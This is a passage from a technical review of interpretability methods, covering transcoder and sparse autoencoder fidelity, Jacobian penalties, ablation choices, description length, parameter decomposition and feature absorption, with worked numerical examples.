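Each term has its own encoder vector e, threshold b and matrices U and V. The function φ switches the term on for some inputs, and UV then transforms the whole activation x. In experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the matrices could each respond to changes in 32 to 512 directions. On the 18-layer model, the new method matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, and its faithfulness was more stable as its size increased.

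The limit on the number of directions does not explain why larger transcoders did worse, because it depends on how many latents are active, not on dictionary size. A larger dictionary may have more room for latents that fit particular inputs and respond wrongly when those inputs change, but the experiments do not test this.

The decomposition is more faithful, but its parts are harder to understand. Lindsey and colleagues could tell when a matrix was active about as easily as they could for a latent, but they found the matrix's effect on the activation harder to interpret. Many connections ran through matrices that activate on common words such as "is". Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

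### Training on the Jacobian

Olah suggests adding the mismatch between the Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss:

penalty = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between all entries of the two matrices. For activations with 4,096 entries, each matrix has nearly 17 million entries per token, so computing them all would be extremely expensive. A random vector v gives a cheaper estimate:

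penalty = K × average over v of ‖J(MLP)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

K is a constant that equals 1 if each entry of v is randomly chosen to be +1 or −1. This estimate takes little compute with backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients.

The latent that memorised the input (1, 1, 1) in the absolute-value toy model shows how the penalty works. At that input, J(MLP) has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but J(transcoder) consists entirely of ones, because the memorising latent makes every output depend on every input. Six entries differ by 1, and the penalty is 6, although the reconstruction error is zero. The random estimate agrees:

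| v | J(MLP)v | J(transcoder)v | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 3) | 12 |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

Of the eight possible vectors of +1s and −1s, two give 12 and six give 4, for an average of 6.

When Olah trained with this penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, though the latents for the three separate entries remained slightly rotated. The note demonstrates the method only on this toy model. The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still lists the method as a proposed solution.

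A transcoder can reduce the Jacobian penalty without copying the model's mechanism, a trick known as gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks. The review therefore overstates the penalty's effect when it says the penalty forces the transcoder to learn a more similar procedure. For example, a latent computing ReLU(10x − 9.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, so it adds little to the output or to an L1 penalty, but its slope is 10. Such latents can correct the Jacobian at the training points. A tanh penalty discourages them because it comes closer to counting active latents. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

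Even a genuine perfect match may be undesirable if the model uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over 10 neurons that also help represent other features. When only that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce interference along with the mechanism. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 on Gemma 3 4B, and some of the shortfall may be interference that a good explanation should omit, but nobody knows how much.

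Jacobian matching is also awkward to apply to cross-layer transcoders. Applied separately to each layer, it should expose the XOR shortcut, because the shortcut's second-layer output does not respond to the second layer's input. But it would also penalise a latent that correctly merges several layers of repeated work, since that latent's later outputs do not respond to those layers' inputs either.

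### Dependence on the method of ablation

Ablation requires choosing what to remove and what to put in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same method. They then retested a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for".

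The score was the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" with everything outside the circuit ablated, as a percentage of the difference in the full model. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%.

| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, ignoring the positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
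| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Average each sentence's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections at the specified tokens, which best represents the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%. Scores also varied greatly between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average was good even though the circuit did not explain many of the sentences.

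The choice of replacement signal can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model whose weights were compiled from a short program rather than learned in training. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position. The connection seems unnecessary when its signal is replaced with the signal from another text, which leaves the positions unchanged, but essential when the signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys them.

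Which answer is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits by replacing activations with ones from other texts, but graded the results against the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both the search and the grading, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. They recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and decide what the circuit should explain.

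Comparing two models' responses to the same perturbation avoids some of this difficulty, because it measures whether the models agree rather than whether performance survives. The result still depends on the type, place and size of the perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues tried several types and layers, and had to rescale their perturbations to compare different transcoders fairly. Some methods for decomposing a model's weights instead search for the most damaging ablation.

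### Recent tests on open models

Incomplete descriptions still make interventions hard to replicate. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models and open cross-layer transcoders to try to reproduce Anthropic's well-known report that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Anthropic reported that latents for the planned word were active at the line break before the line ending in that word. The original gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the missing settings had to be worked out for the replication.

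The interventions reproduced the shape of the original effect, but no test found latents for the planned word at the line break. The models may have been too small, and the paper proposes looking for the full result in models above 2.6 billion parameters. It also warns that an intervention can distort the behaviour used to measure its effect. For example, strengthening a latent for a word may make the model output that word directly, whether or not the model uses the latent for planning.

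Shabalin and Piotrowski's main test of faithfulness compared only Jacobians, and they list the lack of intervention tests as a limitation, but one of their case studies did intervene. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that closely matched these neurons. Removing the latents' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing other latents that wrote to the same part of the activation had no strong effect. The result shows that the matching latents carry information the model needs, but the experiment did not test a whole sequence of steps.

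A reader commenting on the blog version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* proposed testing whether per-layer replacements stay closer to the original model than cross-layer ones on inputs outside the training data. The researchers thought this might also be worth trying on language models. They added, as a possibly related puzzle, that their cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised passages, which should be the easiest case.

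They added that agreement on every input would not prove that the mechanisms match, since repeated addition and long multiplication always give the same product. Stopping the calculation partway would distinguish the two. For 12 × 34, long multiplication might have reached 48, the product of 12 and 4, while adding 34 twelve times would have reached a multiple of 34, such as 68.

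## The identity decomposition: why fidelity alone cannot define a good decomposition

A decomposition that copies its input passes every test described so far, including the intervention tests, but explains nothing. Any usable standard must therefore combine fidelity with another criterion.

### A perfect copy

For an activation with n entries, give an SAE two latents per entry:

ReLU(xᵢ), with decoder vector eᵢ

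ReLU(−xᵢ), with decoder vector −eᵢ

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first latent equals the entry when it is positive, and the second equals its absolute value when it is negative. For the activation (2, −3), the four latents are 2, 0, 0 and 3, and the decoder returns 2 · (1, 0) + 3 · (0, −1) = (2, −3). This identity decomposition has the form of an ordinary ReLU SAE. For GPT-2 small it would have 1,536 latents, with about 768 active on every token.

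| Criterion | Identity decomposition |
|---|---|
| FVU | 0 |
| Rise in loss and KL divergence after splicing | 0 |
| Loss recovered | 100% with any baseline |
| Residual | Zero on every token |
| Response to a change made earlier in the model | Same as the original's |

For an MLP, the neurons themselves are an identity decomposition. A transcoder whose latents are the MLP's neurons, with the MLP's own matrices as encoder and decoder, computes exactly what the MLP computes, by the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers can build attribution graphs from neurons instead of transcoder latents. If they keep every neuron, the graph has no error nodes and its replacement score is 1.

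In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object to describing a network neuron by neuron because the description, though perfectly accurate, would be far too long and made of polysemantic parts.

Fidelity does not determine a basis. For activations with two entries, one can use latents for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ (each with a partner for negative values) and the decoder vectors (½, ½) and (½, −½). The activation (3, 1) then gives 4 and 2, and the decoder again returns (3, 1). Any other invertible change of coordinates also works. Every fidelity measure scores this decomposition and the identity decomposition equally. But if the model stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), the new latents match the features one to one, whereas each feature activates two latents of the identity decomposition.

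Sparsity does distinguish them. When only the first feature is present, as in the activation (2, 2), the identity decomposition uses two active latents, while the new decomposition uses only one.

### A perfect lookup table

Sparsity rules out the identity decomposition but favours the opposite extreme, a dictionary that gives every activation a in the training data its own latent, with a/‖a‖ as both encoder and decoder direction. On each token, the dictionary keeps only the largest latent. For a training activation a, its own latent has the value ‖a‖ and any latent with a different direction has a smaller value, so the reconstruction is exactly a, with zero error and an L0 of 1.

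The table's SAE loss is therefore only λ per token, the penalty for one active latent. A decomposition that correctly identified ten features on a token, with no reconstruction error, would have a loss of 10λ. So if the dictionary can be as large as the data, the table has the lower loss. The memorising latent in Olah's toy model is in effect one entry of such a table.

Testing on new activations only partly reveals the problem with the table. If the closest stored direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a new activation, the error is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the activation's squared norm. But a bigger table contains closer matches, and a table with an entry for every possible text would already contain every activation it was tested on.

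### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a measure that penalises both extremes. Imagine sending a model's activations to someone who has the decoder. For each token, the message lists the active latents and their values, which takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits per value and D the number of latents in the dictionary. Among all SAEs whose error is below a chosen tolerance, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description.

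A residual stream activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so sending it directly at 8 bits per entry takes 18,432 bits. An SAE with 60 active latents out of 16,384 needs 14 bits to name each active latent and 8 bits for its value. That comes to 60 × 22 = 1,320 bits, about one-fourteenth as many.

However, the two messages don't carry the same information. Suppose that the SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, spread evenly over the entries. There are two ways to make the comparison fair:

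- Send the residual too. Its entries vary half as much as the original ones, so each takes one bit less at the same precision. The total is 1,320 + 2,304 × 7 = 17,448 bits, only 5% less than sending the activation directly.
- Allow the direct message the same error. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the theoretical minimum for a 25% error is ½ log₂(1/0.25) = 1 bit per entry, or 2,304 bits. The SAE's message is then 43% shorter.

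Most of the fourteenfold saving therefore came from what the SAE left out. Both corrections are rough, because real activations vary unevenly, which would shorten the direct message further, and the SAE's values might need fewer than 8 bits.

The lookup table requires another correction. The formula omits the decoder, because it has to be sent only once and its share per token shrinks as the data grow. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but the table gains an entry with every new activation. For 10 million activations, with dictionaries stored at 8 bits per number, the totals are:

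| | Message, bits per activation | Dictionary, bits per activation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity decomposition | 18,432 | About 0 | 18,432 |
| SAE | 1,320 | 30 | 1,350 |
| Lookup table | 32 | 18,432 | 18,464 |

Without the dictionary column, the lookup table would win easily.

Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the bits needed to send the dictionary in their GPT-2 example. They compare an SAE (1,405 bits per token) with the raw activations (5,376 bits) and with a table that has an entry for every possible 128-token text (13,993 bits). The last figure appears to be a mistake. Naming an entry in the table takes 1,999 bits and giving its value takes 7. The formula adds these to get 2,006 bits, but 13,993 is their product. The SAE still has the shortest message, but as they acknowledge, it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact. The better reason to reject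 the table is that its dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries, too many for anyone to send or store.

Description length also gives a different verdict from sparsity on how finely to divide features. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one latent for each, or it can add a third latent for "both" and reserve the first two for tokens where only one is present. Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the message by its entropy, the average number of bits that an ideal code needs to say which latents are active:

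| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The third latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only if the features occur together often enough.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths to the same error. The narrow SAEs, which had many active latents, learned small fragments of digits, while the very wide and sparse ones learned nearly whole digits that resembled training images. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. This is encouraging, although they judged the latents by eye and the images are much simpler than a language model's activations.

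A short description can still be unreadable, like a compressed computer file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that one can understand each latent separately and add up the results. An SAE's decoder allows this because it only adds vectors, while a decoder that combined latents nonlinearly might produce shorter descriptions that are harder to understand.

### Neurons as a baseline

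The identity decomposition is also useful as a baseline. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. With no threshold, the neurons reproduce the MLP exactly. Raising the threshold lowers L0 and increases the error.

For example, suppose that four neurons have activations of 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that their output weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A threshold of 1 keeps two neurons and loses 1.2% of the output's squared length, while a threshold of 3 keeps one and loses 14.8%. Repeating this for many thresholds gives a curve of error against sparsity. By this standard, a transcoder is no improvement over the neurons unless its error is below the curve at the same sparsity.

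Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and thresholded neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores. Cross-layer transcoders did best on all three measures, and per-layer transcoders also clearly beat the neurons. Interpretability belongs in the comparison because raising the threshold also makes the neurons easier to interpret.

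This baseline is fairly weak because it discards neurons without replacing them. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, neurons with a trained correction can beat transcoders on KL divergence. So a transcoder's advantage over neurons depends on the measure and on what correction is added to the neurons.

### Decomposing the weights

Another way to exclude the trivial solutions is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues treat all the weights as one long vector and look for components that meet three conditions:

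- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the model's weights.
- **Minimality:** on any input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the output.
- **Simplicity:** each component spans few layers, and its matrices have low rank, meaning that they read from and write to few independent directions.

Faithfulness in this sense is stricter than matching outputs, since different weights can give the same outputs, but it is still easy to achieve. A single component that contains all the weights is faithful and minimal, and only the simplicity requirement rules it out. A decomposition that makes each weight its own component is faithful and simple, but a typical input would need a huge number of components, so the minimality requirement rules it out.

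A lookup table can still satisfy all three conditions. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2, and we split this weight into components of 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 2. We declare that the first component handles half of the inputs and the second handles the rest. One simple component then suffices for each input, but the model does not divide its inputs this way.

Braun and colleagues therefore want the unused components to be removable in any combination, wholly or in part. The example fails this test because, on an input assigned to the first component, removing only the −2 leaves 2 + 2 = 4, which doubles the answer.

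Nobody can test every combination, so each version of the method approximates the test differently. Braun and colleagues' version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It keeps the most important ones and trains them to reproduce the output. Each component is as large as the whole model. The method worked only on toy models, with carefully chosen settings.

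Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with subcomponents, each a rank-one matrix within a single layer. A small network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Essential subcomponents always stay at full strength, while removable ones can take any strength. The training loss penalises changes in the output and high values of g. This version recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some that defeated the first version.

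Removing subcomponents at random can miss rare but damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search that chooses r to do as much damage as possible, and trained the decomposition to withstand it. It also penalised subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which discourages combining unrelated functions in one subcomponent.

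### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up being used, and on average 205 had non-zero importance at each token.

The table gives the model's cross-entropy with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

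| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with non-zero importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The compute column makes small differences look large, because late training lowers the loss very slowly.

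The search for damaging combinations gave much worse results. It may weaken subcomponents only to the extent that the method considers them unimportant, and each step adjusts their strengths to increase the damage:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore much worse than random guessing. The search also must use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, so it cannot tailor the damage to a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

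But they don't aim for complete robustness. Suppose that 100 unused subcomponents each add a little interference to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. With all of them on, or all off, the total is zero. At random strengths, it is typically about 0.3 from zero. An adversary that keeps only the positive ones can raise it to 5. A model with superposition may contain many such small effects, and a method that had to withstand every combination would classify them all as important.

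The decomposition seems to resist becoming a lookup table. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, about 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their available latents.

The parameter decomposition was also less sensitive to the test conditions. For this comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the model's outputs and replaced all four MLPs. Per-layer transcoders trained to take the original residual stream as input raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on that stream, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received a stream already altered by earlier replacements. The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case. The transcoders scored better in the first test partly because they had been trained under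 its conditions.

Even with these extra conditions, the method does not find a unique decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the directions that subcomponents read from and write to, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way to reconstruct activations. They are unsure how much this matters, because a network might have many equally faithful decompositions.

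### Constraint, trade-off or tie-breaker

Ranking decompositions by either fidelity or simplicity, and using the other only to break ties, fails to select a good decomposition. If simplicity comes first, the top-ranked decomposition returns the mean activation for every token, which needs no active latents but explains none of the variance. If fidelity comes first, the identity decomposition ranks highest, because it has no error and learned decompositions always have some.

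A trade-off minimises a weighted sum of the two, as the usual SAE loss does. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that their three conditions can conflict, so they also weight each one and minimise the total. This suits training, which needs a single number to minimise, but the result depends on the weights. In Braun and colleagues' description-length formula, a constant α sets the penalty for each additional rank in a component. All components merge into the original weight vector when α is zero, which brings back the trivial solution, and everything splits into rank-one pieces when α is very large. A trade-off can also sacrifice something essential, as when the SAE in the earlier toy example dropped the entry that decided the model's answer.

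Ayonrinde and colleagues treat fidelity as a constraint. They fix a tolerance and choose the shortest description within it. This is the best of the three for comparing finished decompositions, because it prevents a decomposition from looking simpler just by leaving more out. Its practical drawback is the compute needed to train many SAEs to find those within the tolerance.

The constraint also has to specify the measure and the test conditions. If the loss could rise by at most 0.15 under random ablation, the 67-million-parameter model's decomposition would pass, since its loss rises by 0.13. The same decomposition would fail almost any limit under a long enough search for damaging ablations.

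## High fidelity without the right features

The identity decomposition is easy to reject because it is not sparse, and the lookup table because it needs an enormous dictionary. But an SAE of ordinary size and sparsity can also score well on fidelity without finding the features that produced the activations. Researchers have shown this with artificial activations whose features they knew, and with SAEs in which they froze some parts during training.

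### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions. Each direction had a 0.625% chance of being present, so an activation contained 20 of them on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of directions and the average number present.

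Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between activations. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents. A TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues think that the looser designs make it easier for training to settle on other solutions.

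An explained variance of 67% is not low by current standards, since the open Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 16,384 latents reach about 69%. A rough calculation suggests how the wrong directions can do so well. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. If we measure each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, the 20 features present add interference of about 0.5 to every measurement, while a feature that is present has a typical value of 1. Around 50 absent features would then have measured values of at least 1. Even an SAE with the correct dictionary can therefore choose many wrong latents, which reduces its advantage over an SAE with a wrong dictionary.

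In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%, so missing the rare features adds little error.

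Explained variance was more informative on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by average similarity to the true features. The absolute level of explained variance was still misleading, since a BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents and a TopK SAE with 20 both explained about 90% of the variance but had average similarities of 0.49 and 0.64.

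An SAE can also have the right directions and still give the features the wrong values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features stored in two entries. The first entry holds feature A, and the second holds B minus C. If the true values are A = 0.5, B = 1.0 and C = 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that minimises reconstruction error can assign A = 0.5, B = 0.2 and C = 0 instead. The reconstruction is exact, but A looks like the strongest feature and C looks absent. Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when features are so sparse that two are almost never present together.

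### Freezing parts of the SAE

Nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used controls instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and restricted what some of them could learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at random values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay at random values, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and decoder.
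- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
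| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for each concept, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

The controls do well on concept detection partly because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents, some of which will track a concept by chance. The frozen-decoder control also benefits because its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, so a random decoder need not lower them. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for those scores, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

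Training can move the soft-frozen decoder's directions far from their random starting points. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component anywhere. A latent that started perpendicular to a feature could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that random starting directions have almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but this does not rule out partial alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which leaves a free component of only 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68.

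Reconstruction separated the trained SAEs from the controls better than the other tests did. Across two models, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better on concept detection in only 21 and on causal editing in 20. Even the soft-frozen SAE in the table left about 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one. The controls therefore cast more doubt on the other tests than on reconstruction, although they show that an SAE with heavily restricted directions can reach an explained variance of 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

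Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations. Explained variance and interpretability scores were broadly similar to those for the trained models. Loss recovered was uninformative for the random models, because they predict text very badly with or without the SAE. Their SAE latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens and did not become more complex in later layers. These SAEs may well have been faithful to the random networks' activations, whose structure could come largely from the text. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

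### A latent that stops firing on part of its concept

Sparsity can favour the wrong features even when reconstruction is perfect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for a feature that always accompanies a more specific one, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short". Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The activation is s + t on the word "short" and s on other words that start with S. Now consider SAEs with these two latents, where δ is between 0 and 1:

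| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| S latent | s − δt | s |
| "Short" latent | t | t + δs |

On other S-words, the S latent is 1, the "short" latent is 0, and the reconstruction is s. On "short", the S latent is 1 − δ and the "short" latent is 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. As δ rises, the S latent responds less to "short", and the "short" latent takes over its role on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

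In their toy experiment, the general feature is present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%. With an L1 penalty, the average penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ):

| δ | S latent on "short" | Reconstruction error | L1 penalty | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training therefore favours full absorption. Some SAEs multiply the penalty by the length of the latent's decoder vector, which is √2 for the "short" latent at δ = 1. The penalty would then be 0.271, still below 0.30.

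These SAEs return identical vectors on every input in the data, so splicing cannot distinguish them, but an intervention can. If we remove s from the activation on "short", leaving only t, the SAE with δ = 0 returns t, but the one with δ = 1 returns s + t, putting back the direction we removed. Its squared error is as large as the activation's squared norm.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity to the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. *SAEBench* describes the typical result as a latent that fires on 95%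 of S-words and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who reads only the texts on which the latent fires would not notice the missing words.

### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

If many dictionaries reconstruct activations about equally well, SAEs trained from different random starts may learn different ones. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, while most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, explained variance was 0.86.

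Two papers at ICML 2026 measured this delay. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. To compare two dictionaries, Liu matched each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but this average kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value.

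The amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was only modestly below the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same latent in the reference. The share was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. A fair ceiling for these shares is the overlap between two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens, which may be well below 100%.

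Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries converge if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. More data makes the training loss a better estimate of the loss on all text, but it cannot make the best solution unique.

Longer training does not remove all the differences between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the runs. With up to 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

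Better reconstruction can even come with lower reproducibility:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |

The stable latents matter more to fidelity. Removing a set of them harmed reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Measuring stability also revealed a failure that could not be seen from interpretability scores. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but many still had high interpretability scores.

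Reproducibility doesn't guarantee the right features either. In the absorption example, every run that minimises the penalty ends at δ = 1, so they could all learn the same misleading S latent.

### Does a different dictionary have to be wrong?

Someone who puts fidelity first can object that a list of true features exists only for synthetic data. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. A dictionary could therefore differ from a researcher's list and still describe the model correctly.

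The example with A, B and C supports this objection. The model's later layers also receive only (0.5, 0.2), and this activation is the same whether B and C were 1.0 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0. The SAE's decomposition is incorrect about how the activation arose, but it leaves out nothing those layers could use.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results also support the view that reconstruction does little to determine the basis. Their unstable latents differed between runs but lay in largely the same subspace. They reproduced this in synthetic data by placing 20 features in a shared two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the plane, but the individual latents reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

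*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, similarly treats dictionaries from different random starts as "different but equally valid decompositions". It also reports that a measure of where causal effects are concentrated stayed stable across retrained networks, but this does not show that different SAEs of one network give the same causal account.

The objection is a sound defense of claims about a whole reconstruction or a subspace, provided that the reconstruction is good, but not of claims about single latents. An SAE that misses a third of the variance is at best an incomplete description. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers usually label, steer and intervene on latents one at a time. If a latent appears in one run and not in the next, it is weak evidence that the model has a matching feature. A monitor that relied on the S latent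 would miss "short", whichever list of features one prefers.

Researchers can also test some of these claims on the model without knowing its true features. Chanin and colleagues found the "starts with S" direction by training a classifier on labelled words. Removing the "short" latent's contribution strongly reduced Gemma's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When they took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent first, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the classifier's general "starts with S" direction on "short", although the SAE's S latent did not fire there.

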